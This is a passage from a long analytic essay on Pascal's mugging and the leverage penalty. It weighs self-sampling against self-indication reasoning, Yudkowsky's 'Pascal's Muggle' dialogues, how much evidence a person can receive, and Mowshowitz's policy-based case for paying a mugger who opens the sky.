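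| Rule | Odds of W against O | Expected lives at stake | If N is 10^40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in the reference class | pM/(kN) | pM/k | 10^-22 |
| SIA | p/k | Np/k | 10^7 |
| SSA, only those who hear the story | p | Np | 10^10 |

SSA doesn't specify its reference class. Bostrom takes it to be all intelligent observers, for simplicity, but says his thought experiments might suggest that this class is too broad. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* notes that SSA has many potentially counterintuitive implications, and tries to do without SSA. Anyone who narrows the class to avoid those implications has to check that it still includes the mugger's victims, since it could easily exclude people in a simulation that the listener will never see.

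### Can the penalty survive under SIA?

These results are awkward for Hanson if he endorses SIA, as another commenter in the 2013 discussion reported. In a comment on *Pascal's Muggle*, Hanson wrote that the post had not misunderstood his suggestion, though he didn't think he had given it much thought at the time. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem.

The commenter pointed out that the two-world model leaves out worlds in which a vast number of people are in the listener's situation and have no leverage. Under SIA, a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of Hanson's observations gets 3↑↑↑3 times as much weight. A world in which a single person with his observations can affect 3↑↑↑↑3 creatures with different observations gets no such increase. The mugger's world therefore has to be weighed against the worlds without leverage that the model omits.

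Adding one such world to the model changes the result. Suppose it is an enlarged version of O, with prior c and N people, in which the same share of people, k/M, meet lying muggers. It then contains Nk/M people who could be the listener, compared with one in W. If N is large enough for the enlarged world to outweigh O, the odds of W are about pM/(ckN), and the expected number of lives is pM/(ck). This is the SSA figure divided by c, and it again does not depend on N.

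This is small as long as p is much smaller than c, and the complexity penalty gives a reason to expect that. The descriptions of W and the enlarged world both specify N, but only the description of W also includes a Matrix Lord. If the Lord adds 100 bits to the description, p/c is about 10^-30, and the expected number of lives is again 10^-22. Hanson can therefore accept SIA and still refuse the mugger, provided that enormous ordinary worlds have a higher prior probability than enormous worlds with Matrix Lords.

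But the listener must then believe that he almost certainly lives in one of these enormous worlds, although he has no astronomical evidence for it. Critics of SIA find this kind of conclusion the hardest to accept. They call it the Presumptuous Philosopher, after a thought experiment in which a philosopher tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the universe, because one implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore almost certainly true. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is still better than SSA, and that we should consider accepting this conclusion.

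In an earlier online version of his argument, he also treats muggings as a problem for SIA. Someone might suggest to a listener that a Graham's number of copies of him, all having exactly his experiences, are hidden in his closet. Graham's number is far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3 but has a short description, so the suggestion gets only a small complexity penalty, and SIA multiplies its weight by the number of copies. This mugger doesn't need to threaten anyone, because the problem comes from the listener's beliefs and not his utilities. If the number of copies can grow faster than the complexity penalty reduces the weights, the weights of all such worlds add up to infinity, and the listener can't turn them into probabilities.

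In his informal version, Carlsmith grants that this is a problem, but finds some comfort in expected utility theory having a similar one. People can make up ridiculously large numbers of lives to save, and he doesn't conclude that lives aren't worth saving. This is a reasonable defence of SIA as a theory of self-location, but it is less help to someone who wants the leverage penalty to repair expected utility theory, because under SIA the penalty has the same fault it is meant to fix.

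The agent could limit the size of the worlds it considers. If, at every size, a world with an honest Lord is at most r times as probable in advance as an ordinary world, then the expected number of lives is at most about rM/k, however high the limit. Without a limit, the agent has to divide one infinite total by another. SIA also makes an observer certain that the universe is infinite, as the same online version acknowledges, and Yudkowsky's count of deciders fails for infinite populations.

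### Victims who do not exist yet

In the model, the N victims exist whatever the listener does. This fits the 2013 offer, in which the Matrix Lord saves people already in his simulations. In the 2007 threat, however, he will create and kill his victims only if the listener refuses to pay. If the listener pays, those people never exist, so the listener was never a rare exception in a vast population.

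SSA can still lower the probability of a world because of people who have yet to be born. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a device that will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that humanity survives for millions of years if the digit is odd. Someone who starts with equal probabilities and then considers how early he was born becomes almost certain that the digit is even and humanity is doomed. Schwarz says this conclusion seems unreasonable.

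Bostrom adds a choice in a story about Adam and Eve, the first two humans, who know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them that they can make love without worrying about pregnancy. It argues that Eve almost certainly won't conceive, because if she did, they would turn out to be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable. This reasoning is valid under SSA, even if Eve knows everything about human reproduction.

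In the next case, Adam uses the same reasoning to hunt. He and Eve have a method that is certain to produce a child, and they firmly intend to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The prior probability of a deer is one in ten thousand. If they would otherwise have two billion descendants, being the first two people is a billion times more probable if the deer comes. The odds are then about 100,000 to 1 that it will come, so Adam doesn't need to go out hunting.

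A listener who firmly intends to refuse the mugger is in Adam's position. He has made sure that, if the mugger is honest, N more people will exist. He would then be one of the few people who are not victims, so under SSA he concludes that the mugger is almost certainly lying. A listener who intends to pay can't reason this way, because no victims will exist whether or not the mugger is honest.

The listener's odds that the stranger is honest depend on whether he expects to pay. Suppose the honest Lord's world contains the same M people as the ordinary world, one of whom hears the true threat, and the N victims are added only if that person refuses. If the listener is certain to pay, the odds are p to k, or 10^-33, with no leverage penalty. If he is certain to refuse, they are about pM/(kN), with the full penalty.

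Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each act by what it would expect if it learned that it had performed that act. Given that it refuses, the expected number of deaths is pM/k, or 10^-22. Avoiding that isn't worth five dollars, so the agent can safely refuse.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by its effects. Whether the stranger is honest is already settled, so the agent needs a probability for it before deciding, and that probability depends on the agent's guess about its own decision. Bostrom describes a similar circularity in his story of UN++, a world government in 2100. UN++ resolves to enlarge the human population enormously after every gamma-ray burst on a list, which under SSA makes the bursts improbable. On some views of causation, he says, a government that followed causal decision theory should do whatever it initially guesses it will do.

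The mugger's victim faces the same circularity, but here it favors paying. Suppose a causal agent assigns probability s to eventually paying. The expected number of lives lost by refusing is then about s × Np/k, plus the usual 10^-22. If N is a googolplex, this stays below one life only if s is no more than about one in a googolplex. An agent with any ordinary doubt about its own resolve should therefore pay, and once it notices this, it has even more reason to expect that it will. So SSA protects an evidential agent against the 2007 threat, but hardly ever a causal one.

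Bostrom denies that the Adam and Eve cases refute SSA. He says that Adam has good reason to expect a deer but no power over deer, and that if Adam had tried his scheme, almost certainly none would have come. An observer outside Adam's reference class who knew the same facts would still put the chance at one in ten thousand. Adam is reasoning correctly in very unusual circumstances, which will sometimes mislead anyone who reasons from probabilities. Bostrom points out that nobody blames SSA when ten of the hundred prisoners in the first dungeon lose their bets.

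This defence works better for Adam than for the mugger's victim, because it depends only on how many people make the mistake, not on how much harm the mistake does. If the Lord is honest, only one person reaches the wrong conclusion, but N people die because of it. Suppose that, before anyone knows which world is actual, an agent chooses the rule that everyone who hears the threat should pay. In the ordinary world the rule leads to k payments, and with probability p it saves N lives, so it saves an expected Np/k lives per payment, which is the SIA figure. An agent that chose its rules this way would pay the mugger even if it accepted SSA.

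### The cost of an address

The complexity penalty can also give a factor of 1/N, without random sampling. A program that describes a whole world doesn't predict what any one observer will see, because it doesn't specify which observer that is. The agent therefore also has to count the bits needed to pick one observer out of the fully described world. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noted that a leverage penalty proportional to N sounds very much like the penalty for these extra bits.

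Picking one of eight people takes 3 bits, and picking one of N usually takes about log2 N. The complexity penalty halves the prior for each bit, so log2 N extra bits divide the prior by N. The address that picks out one person among a googolplex is about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, the same length that the Matrix Lord hypothesis needed for the complexity penalty to offset its stakes. On this view, the leverage penalty is the ordinary complexity penalty applied to the listener's place in the world as well as to the world. Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, had already proposed a theory like this, called UDASSA. It gives an observer more weight when a shorter program can specify the world and locate the observer in it.

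But log2 N is only the usual length of an address. There are few short descriptions, so in a world of a googolplex people nearly everyone has an address about as long as the figure above. Someone in a special position can have a much shorter one. "The first person" is a short address in a world of any size, and so is "the person whose decision affects the most others". A program could find that person by simulating the whole world and comparing everyone in it. This would take an unimaginably long time, but the complexity penalty doesn't depend on running time.

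Suppose this search adds 50 bits to the program for the mugger's world. The penalty for being the decider is then 2^-50, or about 10^-15, instead of one in a googolplex. Multiplying a googolplex by 10^-15, and by a further 2^-400 for the Matrix Lord, leaves its exponent almost unchanged. The location penalty is therefore too small in the one case where it was needed, because enormous leverage makes a person easy to pick out.

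Yudkowsky's count of deciders avoids this by giving everyone in a world equal weight, which is why the average person can't decide more than 100 fates. If people with short addresses get more weight, the average has no such limit. An agent could insist that everyone's address be equally long, but it would then be assuming SSA's random sampling rather than deriving it from simplicity.

Someone in the 2013 discussion raised a related case about evidence. Suppose a world with N people has short laws that give a visible tag to everyone except you. You could then tell exactly who you are by seeing that you have no tag. Yudkowsky had argued in *Pascal's Muggle* that nobody's experiences could be rare enough to single them out among 3↑↑↑3 people. He admitted in his reply that he hadn't considered how finite axioms could give "unboundedly large likelihood ratios over your exact situation".

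If the penalty came only from your uncertainty about which of the N people you are, the missing tag would remove it. Bostrom discusses a version of SSA like this, in which people stop treating themselves as random samples once they know their own position. He calls it "fairly toothless" because it no longer supports the Doomsday argument. It wouldn't protect anyone from the mugger either, since the listener already knows he is the decider and not a victim.

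The penalty works in the tag case only if it lowers the probability of the tagged world as a whole, which it does under the full version of SSA. Your chance of having no tag is 1/N in the tagged world and 1 in a world without tags, so having no tag lowers the odds of the tagged world by a factor of N. Yudkowsky suggested this answer himself, but noticed that it also seemed to reproduce Doomsday-type arguments. He was right, because both arguments use a person's unusual position as evidence against a large population. Under SIA, having no tag doesn't lower the odds of the tagged world, because that world still contains one person who could be you, however many others it has.

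### People who overhear the mugger

The commenter who compared the penalty to a location cost also asked what bystanders should think. People in the street who hear the mugger's offer have no leverage, so perhaps they can believe him. But if one of them stepped in to help, that person would gain leverage, and the chance of success would fall by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

The model gives a more sensible answer. Suppose that b people overhear each mugger, honest or lying, and that b is tiny compared with N. The chance of being a bystander is about b/N in W and bk/M in O. The b cancels, so the odds of W are pM/(kN), the same as for the listener. Under SIA the odds are p to k for both. The bystanders have no leverage, but under SSA being so close to someone who does is just as improbable. One commenter in the discussion called the bystander question a good argument for treating the leverage penalty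 as a special case of a location penalty, and thought this was more or less what Hanson had proposed.

This agreement holds only if there are few bystanders. If the Matrix Lord showed the scene in the street to all N of his victims, almost everyone in W would have watched it, so the victims' odds of W would not include the factor of 1/N. They could reasonably believe the Lord while the listener, under SSA, remained sure that he was lying. Their evidence differs from the listener's because they know that they are watching.

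Another comment rejects a location penalty altogether. It describes a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people with a single lottery, which Catherine wins. A lottery official comes to her door and asks for her ID card. On the same day, one person in 3↑↑3 has dressed up as an official and is stealing ID cards as a prank. Should Catherine hand over her card?

To use smaller numbers, suppose that the planet has 10 billion people and that one in 10,000 of them is a prankster with one victim. A million people then meet a false official and one person meets the real one. Catherine's chance of having won is about one in a million, so she should take the risk only if the prize is worth at least about a million times as much as the card. The people around her should give the same odds. The comment concluded that her position carries no penalty of its own, and that she needs to know only the ratio of real officials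 to pranksters.

That is correct for Catherine. Everyone agrees that the planet has 10 billion people and that the lottery took place, so SSA and SIA give the same odds, as they do for the alien Overlord. A larger planet also has more pranksters, so her odds get worse as the population grows. The mugger's listener can't assume that a larger population contains more liars. In the two-world model, the lying muggers all live in the ordinary world, and their number stays at k however many victims the honest Lord claims to have.

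He could suppose that the honest Lord's world contains liars too. If one victim in 10^8 also hears a false threat, then under SIA the expected number of lives at stake levels off at about 10^8 as N increases, which is still far too high to justify keeping his five dollars. Under SSA that number remains 10^-22 whether or not any of the victims meet a liar.

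## What should the agent do when the mugger shows evidence?

So far the mugger has offered only his word as evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers more. A badly dressed man in an alley asks for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex lives in return. The listener refuses because he thinks the probability that he himself could save that many lives is about one in a googolplex. The man's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, showing the man sitting at a keyboard. People on the next street scream, so they evidently see it too. When the mugger asks again, the listener still refuses.

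The mugger asks what evidence would convince the listener. He offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to let the listener try out the program that contains the googolplex people. The listener says that neither would help. He is willing to believe that the mugger is a Matrix Lord, but not that five dollars will save a googolplex people, so he is absolutely confident that the mugger is lying.

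Yudkowsky calls this listener Pascal's Muggle, after the Harry Potter word for people without magic. He thinks some form of leverage penalty is necessary, but the scene is an objection to it, because an agent that ignores a hole in the sky seems unresponsive to evidence. The Muggle would also have to reject a well-tested physical theory if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

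### How much evidence can a person receive?

The Muggle refuses because his prior is so small. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit, and n bits multiply the odds by 2^n. Watching 100 coin tosses provides the 100 bits needed to bring the exact sequence to even odds. A hypothesis with a prior of one in a googolplex needs about 3.3 × 10^100 bits to reach even odds.

The Muggle says his eyes send his brain about a hundred megabits a second, and about one megabit a second remains after the first stage of processing. The table shows how long he would have to watch at that lower rate if each bit of data supplied one bit of evidence.

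| Prior probability | Evidence needed for even odds | Time at one megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 30 bits | 0.00003 seconds |
| 2^-100 | 100 bits | 0.0001 seconds |
| One in a googol | 332 bits | 0.0003 seconds |
| One in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 bits | about 10^87 years |

The Muggle also argues that no experience could ever be strong enough evidence. Evidence can have an enormous likelihood ratio only when it would be almost impossible if the hypothesis were false. But he says the chance that his neurons have rearranged themselves at random and produced the same experience will always be higher than one in a googolplex.

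Yudkowsky later estimates that the evidence a human brain takes in over a century could have a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) to 1 "at the absurdly most". He assumes that the brain receives one megabit of data a second and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong.

These assumptions give a lower ceiling than Yudkowsky's. A century lasts about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so a person receives about 3.2 × 10^15 bits. The evidence is strongest if the hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and, if the hypothesis were false, each bit could match the prediction only through a one-in-a-trillion error. Each bit then has a likelihood ratio of 10^12, and multiplying these ratios gives 10^12 to the power of 3.2 × 10^15, or about 10^(3.8 × 10^16). Yudkowsky's exponent is more than two billion times larger.

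The difference doesn't affect his argument. A googolplex has an exponent of 10^100, and evidence at his higher ceiling would reduce that exponent by only one part in 10^74. He also expects other explanations to become the most likely ones long before the evidence reaches the ceiling. One is that the observer is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by chance from random matter, with false experiences. If the mugger's googolplex people exist, some of them will be just as badly deceived. Even if only one in 10^(3.8 × 10^16) of them hallucinated an entire century, that would still be practically a googolplex of people.

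### Could one observation be enough?

One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected that Yudkowsky had confused bits of data with bits of evidence. How much evidence a one or a zero provides depends on how improbable it was. Probability theory allows an agent to assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to the next bit being a zero. A zero would then favor a hypothesis that predicted it by a likelihood ratio of about 3↑↑↑3. An agent could likewise assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to seeing a blue hole in the sky, and believe the mugger as soon as one appeared. The commenter claimed only that the theory allows this, not that it is wise.

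The mathematics is correct, because Yudkowsky's ceiling comes from the assumed error rate and would disappear without errors. But another commenter replied that it would be crazy to be so certain of what one will see. People hallucinate, and light could by chance arrive in a pattern that looks exactly like a Matrix Lord. An agent that gave such accidents a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 would be assuming its senses are far more reliable than it has reason to think.

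A further reply was that no amount of experience could justify such certainty. Even after seeing an enormous number of ones and no zeros, a rational agent wouldn't give a probability that low to the next bit being a zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a zero after n ones in a row, which is about 3 × 10^-16 after a century of ones at a megabit a second.

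The world in which everyone except you has a visible tag is a counterexample only if practically nobody with a tag ever fails to see it. Seeing no tag then has a likelihood ratio of about N, and Yudkowsky agreed in the discussion that a ratio that large would justify an equally large change of mind. But if one tagged person in a trillion fails to see their tag, the ratio is only a trillion to 1, however many people there are.

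Someone else applied the ceiling on evidence to the penalty itself. If a lifetime of evidence can't raise a probability from one in a googolplex, it can't justify assigning a probability that low either, since everything the agent knows about who can affect whom came through the same senses. This objection is only half right, because the limit on the share of deciders is arithmetic and holds in every finite world, whatever anyone has observed. But to get the penalty from that limit, the agent also has to assume that it should reason as if it could have been anyone, and nobody should be sure of a philosophical position like that to within one part in a googolplex.

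### Paying in proportion to the evidence

Yudkowsky says he realised only recently that an agent that applies the leverage penalty need not behave like the Muggle. In another dialogue, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people, and the listener gives this a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3. After the sky opens, the listener still says that the mugger is almost certainly lying, but gives him five dollars.

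The listener explains that, that morning, he would have put the probability of seeing such a thing at less than one in a billion. The sight is not surprising if the mugger's story is true, so it favors the story by a likelihood ratio of at least a billion to 1. This raises the story's probability from 1/N to 10^9/N. With N lives at stake, paying the five dollars would save an expected billion lives.

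Since N cancels out, the payment would have mattered just as much to the listener if the mugger had said 3↑↑↑4. The mugger can improve his offer only by showing stronger evidence, and the offer's value rises in proportion to the strength of that evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this is less stupid than the Muggle's behaviour, because the listener at least reacts to what he sees. But Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "overly clever", and he is nervous about an agent that hands over money while claiming a probability of only about 10^9/3↑↑↑3 that the payment does any good.

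This agent is consistent. Its probabilities and choices obey the usual rules, and people often pay to avoid things they don't expect to happen. But it is strange that the agent acts as if a billion lives depended on the payment, yet would bet at almost any odds that none do. The evidence changes its actions but hardly changes what it believes about the mugger's promise.

A commenter suggested a more ordinary reason to pay. The mugger may be able to save a billion people even if he can't save 3↑↑↑3. With a leverage penalty of 1/N, that hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a billion, and evidence favoring it by a billion to 1 brings it to about even odds. The listener can then pay because he thinks the mugger has a fair chance of saving a billion people. The commenter pointed out that this assumes people who can't do what they promised are likely to do a smaller version of it.

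All these calculations leave out the complexity penalty, which at 400 bits lowers the offer's initial value to about 4 × 10^-121 lives. Evidence of a billion to 1 raises this to 4 × 10^-112 lives, so an agent with both penalties would still keep its five dollars. But this agent is much easier to persuade than the Muggle. If five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the agent would pay after evidence of about 10^117 to 1, which is 390 bits, compared with 3.3 × 10^100 bits for the Muggle.

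The evidence also has to distinguish an honest Matrix Lord from a dishonest one. Another commenter said that if the man split the Red Sea, this might be a reason to think he had the powers he claimed, but not that he would save anyone for five dollars. Suppose a lying Lord has a prior of p, an honest one has a prior of p/N because of the leverage penalty, and either would open the sky. The odds that a Lord is lying remain N to 1, however spectacular the display. Even if the listener becomes certain that the man is a Lord, the expected number of lives saved by paying is only N × 1/N, or one.

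In this example, the expected number of lives always roughly equals the probability that the man is a Lord at all. An agent that values five dollars at a thousandth of a life will pay once that probability passes one in a thousand. This behaviour is close to what an ordinary person might do, and it is a better defence of the penalty than the billion lives in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

The limit is higher under the self-sampling assumption, because a lying Lord would also be unlikely to show the display to this particular listener. If the liar's world contains 10^11 people and he shows it to only one of them, the limit is about 10^11 lives. In both cases, the limit doesn't depend on how many people the mugger says he will save. Contrary to what exact proportion would suggest, the value of the offer stops rising with new wonders once the listener is sure of the mugger's powers. After that, only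 evidence of his honesty can raise it.

### Revising the prior

Yudkowsky thinks he would react differently. In his conversation with the mugger, he refuses at first, and accepts that refusing commits him to giving the mugger's claim a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less. The mugger asks whether anyone with an error-prone human brain could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't, but denies that this raises the probability of whatever the mugger happens to claim.

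A general tendency to make mistakes can't increase the probability of every improbable hypothesis. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, someone who is wrong about one thing in a million might conclude that each ticket has at least a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The chances of all the tickets would then add up to at least a million instead of 1. Yudkowsky says that a hypothesis must meet some condition before an agent should worry that it has been too confident that the hypothesis is false.

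Once the sky opens, Yudkowsky tells the mugger, "You turned into a cat." He is quoting his own Harry Potter fan fiction, in which a boy who trusts in science says this to a witch who has just turned into one. He hands over the five dollars, asks whether he can pay another twenty and make some requests, and offers to listen carefully to any explanation of why his prior was wrong. He takes the sight as a sign that the prior should never have been so tiny, while the Muggle keeps the prior and considers the sight far too little evidence to overcome it.

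His reason is that a well-calibrated agent shouldn't find itself in the Muggle's position. Suppose an agent gives a specific claim a probability of 10^-100, and then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10 to 1. By the usual calculation, the probability is now 10^-90. But evidence that misleading should turn up only about once in ten billion tries, which at one try a day means once in 27 million years. The agent is much more likely to have misjudged the evidence or the prior. So if someone thinks the odds against a hypothesis are a quadrillion to 1, and then sees evidence of a billion to 1 in its favour, he should admit that a quadrillion to 1 was wrong rather than settle on odds of a million to 1 against.

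One commenter answered that things this improbable happen whenever people play the board game Risk. Any particular sequence of 130 dice rolls has a prior probability of less than 10^-100, yet the players rightly believe that they saw it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had written the sequence down before the game, and he edited his post to clarify that he meant facts singled out in advance. The mugger's claim qualifies because he made it before he opened the sky.

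### The argument from imagined evidence

Yudkowsky then reveals that the second half of the conversation was imaginary, and the two men are still in the alley under a normal sky. The mugger now argues that because the listener took him seriously after seeing the imagined evidence, he must already give the mugger's claim a probability of at least about 10^-(10^26), since the evidence can't have had a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26) to 1. Even at that probability, saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth far more than the payment, so the mugger concludes that the listener should pay now, without seeing any evidence.

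The mugger's argument works even without the ceiling. By the rules of probability, a hypothesis's prior probability must be at least the probability of the evidence multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis given that evidence. If the listener thinks there is one chance in a billion that the sky will open, and would then give the mugger one chance in a thousand of being honest, the probability that the mugger is honest must already be at least 10^-12.

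The same rule limits any listener who refuses the offer without evidence. If he cares equally about all N lives, he must think the probability that the mugger is honest is below 1/N. Seeing something with a prior probability of one in a billion can't raise that probability above 10^9/N. The listener in Yudkowsky's other dialogue reached this figure, so paying in proportion to the evidence is the most a consistent agent can do with evidence of that strength. A listener can be unmoved by the mugger's words and still be fully convinced when the sky opens only if he also gives the sky's opening a prior probability of about 1/N, which requires the impossibly reliable senses discussed above.

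Yudkowsky accepts that his position is logically incoherent, but thinks this is excusable in an agent with limited computing power. He compares the agent to someone who believes a set of axioms but can't see everything that follows from them. This person might give a theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then see a lemma (an intermediate result) that seems to follow from the axioms and clearly implies the theorem. They now give a probability of 90 per cent to the lemma and the theorem both being true. This is inconsistent with their earlier 50 per cent, because the theorem must be at least as probable as the lemma and the theorem together. When asked again, they give the theorem 91 per cent, because they have learned more about what their own beliefs imply.

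Yudkowsky says he would similarly conclude that something was wrong with the reasoning behind his prior if the mugger opened the sky. But the mugger would have to actually open it, not just ask him to imagine it. A commenter agreed that the mugger has little ground for complaint, since it isn't inconsistent to believe a claim more firmly after learning a good argument for it.

The comparison is imperfect, because the mathematician doesn't know what the lemma will be or what he will conclude from it until he sees it, whereas the mugger's listener has just said what he would conclude from an open sky. Working out what this implies about his present probability takes one multiplication, which the mugger has done for him. Limited computing power is a good excuse for failing to notice an inconsistency, but a weaker one for keeping it after someone has pointed it out.

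The agent has a practical reason to remain inconsistent. Suppose it tried to be consistent by assigning a one-in-a-million probability to the leverage penalty being a mistake. If the penalty were a mistake, only the complexity penalty would remain, and that can't offset a threat to a googolplex people. The extra factor of a million would make no visible difference, so the agent would have to pay the first person who asked. It can therefore admit that the leverage penalty was wrong after the sky opens, but it can't assign any appreciable probability to that beforehand.

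*Pascal's Muggle* describes the mechanism as "a tad underspecified". A reader suspected that this was the hard part of the problem, and Yudkowsky conceded that the mechanism was very underspecified, like almost everything else about how agents with limited computing power should handle uncertainty about logic. He wasn't sure that an artificial agent would need it. A complete rule would have to specify how surprising an observation must be before the agent reconsiders, and what prior it should adopt instead. If the new prior falls more slowly than 1/N, a mugger who triggered the revision could ask for everything the agent has.

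An artificial agent may also have reason to prevent itself from being persuaded in this way. As another commenter pointed out, before the sky opens the agent considers a real offer practically impossible, but gives a meaningful probability to hallucinations and false sensor data. Suppose the chance of a false display is one in a trillion, and falling for it would use up resources that could have saved one life. By the agent's own estimate, being able to revise its prior would then lose 10^-12 lives on average and save about 4 × 10^-121. An agent that can modify itself should therefore commit in advance to treating any such sight as a hallucination, and so become a Muggle permanently.

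Revising the prior is a better answer than proportional payment to the objection that the agent ignores evidence, because the agent ends up believing what the evidence seems to support. But the agent's earlier probabilities don't allow this revision, and the agent would have prevented it if it could.

### Paying as a policy

Most people would probably hand over five dollars if the mugger opened up the sky, but not necessarily because a googolplex lives might be at stake. One commenter noted that the most likely explanations give them other reasons to pay. If they are dreaming, they lose nothing by paying, and if the man really is a Matrix Lord, it seems prudent to do what he wants. The intuition that they should pay therefore only weakly supports any particular theory of how they should calculate.

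Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about rationality and decision-making, used reasons of this kind to reach a different answer in *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017). He would refuse at first and pay once the sky opened. He thinks the chance of meeting a Matrix Lord is far higher than five in a googolplex, so a tiny probability isn't his reason for refusing. After the sky opened, he would still think it more likely that he was dreaming, hypnotised or mad, so being convinced isn't his reason for paying either.

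Mowshowitz thinks the evidence changes who stands to gain from his payment. Anybody can claim to be a Matrix Lord, so if people pay for the claim alone, more swindlers will make it. Tearing open the sky costs far more than five dollars, and anyone who can do it has easier ways of getting money. Swindlers therefore can't exploit a policy of paying only after such displays.

He bases this on functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's predictions of what the agent will do. He gives the example of robbers, who carry guns because people hand over their money at gunpoint, and who would carry bananas if people gave in to those too.

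A reader objected that these reasons all concern the ordinary world, which hardly counts without a leverage penalty. Even if paying attracted a million swindlers, the five million dollars would be negligible compared with a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people. Another reader doubted that the swindlers would come, since people don't go around claiming to be Matrix Lords. An agent that worried about them could also pay until the requests became too frequent, instead of always refusing.

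Mowshowitz replied that his decision is also linked to those of similar agents in other worlds, including the people he might save and the Matrix Lords. If the Lords' ancestors had spent their time mugging one another with stories about Matrix Lords, they might never have built the simulations. He added that not everyone in these worlds can receive a true offer to save so many others, which is very close to Hanson's argument. Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty a crude hack but grants that correct reasoning often leads to something much like it.

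He also allows his probabilities to be inconsistent, for the same reason as Yudkowsky. Hearing the claim is enough to make him replace a prior like 1/3↑↑↑↑3 with a much larger number, and seeing the sky open makes him raise it again. He still refuses before the sky opens because he chose his decision procedure before he heard the claim, when he gave little weight to real Matrix Lords and a lot to liars.

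Mowshowitz's policy responds to evidence, and it explains better than Yudkowsky's calculations why a display of power should count for much more than a promise. But it can't replace the penalty, because without one the possible googolplex of lives outweighs any number of swindlers. It also works best when the mugger asks for very little. Mowshowitz grants that a real Lord might be lying to collect data for his decision theory conference or to win a bet with another Lord, and for five dollars he is happy to take that risk. If the Lord wanted the listener's house, the possibility of a bet would deserve more thought.

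## Can an agent with the penalty still believe in vast influence?

An agent that wrongly disbelieves a man in an alley can still be right about nearly everything else, but *Pascal's Muggle* also describes a case in which the penalty seems to require rejecting strong scientific evidence. A few days after the Matrix Lord vanishes, a colleague at a physics institute shows the Muggle equations for dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The equations are very simple and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The Muggle says they are far too improbable to believe. If they were true, he explains, our descendants could use dark energy to run computers and create about a googolplex people. A war today could prevent those people from ever existing, so we would be in a position to affect a googolplex people, and the prior probability of that is about one in a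 googolplex.

His colleague suggests that everything she does might be so exactly balanced that it has no effect on whether such a civilisation arises. The Muggle doesn't see how, because only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. One person's share of influence over the future can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion, and one ten-trillionth of a googolplex is still practically a googolplex.

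Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* applies this objection to a more everyday case, global warming. If the chance of affecting X people starts at 1/X, we should initially believe that humanity has one chance in hundreds of billions or trillions of being able to do anything about global warming, because a solution would affect everyone born over the coming centuries or millennia. Gwern accepts that climate policy may fail, but calls such odds "unduly pessimistic".

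### Influence that many people share

Gwern's figure treats humanity as one person. The count of deciders limits how many people can control the same fates almost alone, but about eight billion people share whatever influence humanity now has over the climate. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, including those eight billion, and that a trillion more will follow. Someone equally likely to be any of them has about one chance in 140 of being alive now. Checking the date is enough to overcome those odds. Overcoming even a prior of one in a trillion would take only 40 bits of evidence.

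Yudkowsky makes the same allowance for shared influence when he applies the penalty to humanity's whole future. The galaxies we could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, and he supposes, very loosely, that a successful civilisation could turn them into 10^80 centuries of life. The hundred billion humans who have lived on Earth, each for about a century at most, would share responsibility for all of it. As before, he allows for up to 10 decisions that determine each fate. The prior probability of being one of these early humans, with so much at stake, is then 10^11 × 10 / 10^80, or 10^-68.

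Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks that looking around a room provides them. Of the 10^80 centuries of life, only 10^11 belong to people who find themselves in organic bodies on Earth. Almost nobody else in the history of that universe would see such a room, so an observer who sees one can conclude that they are an early human.

Someone might go further and believe that she is one of perhaps 10,000 people whose work against human extinction ends up saving the galaxies. The prior probability of this is 10^-75, which takes 249 bits of evidence to overcome. She needs 226 of those bits to establish that she is an early human at all, and only 23 more to establish that she is one of the 10,000 among a hundred billion early humans. Yudkowsky suggests that the experience of donating to a charity that works on such risks could supply those 23 bits, as long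 as few people hallucinate it. He says that most clever arguments against taking her influence at face value would also imply that she shouldn't believe she lives on Earth.

His general rule is that an agent's picture of the universe must make its experiences at least as rare as its degree of leverage. If you think you have influence that only one person in 10^68 can have, you must also think that no more than about one person in 10^68 has experiences like yours. Otherwise, most people with your experiences are wrong about their influence, and you are probably one of them.

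### Stakes that no experience can match

The rule is easy to satisfy with 10^80 lives but impossible with a googolplex, because with that many lives, people who hallucinate the Muggle's life would far outnumber real early humans. Yudkowsky accepts the same result for 3↑↑↑3 people.

| Position | Prior probability | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One of 8 billion people with influence over a trillion successors | 1 in 140 | 7 bits |
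| One of 10^11 early humans with influence over 10^80 centuries of life | 10^-68 | 226 bits |
| One of 10^4 people who save those 10^80 centuries | 10^-75 | 249 bits |
| One of 10^11 early humans with influence over a googolplex people | about 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

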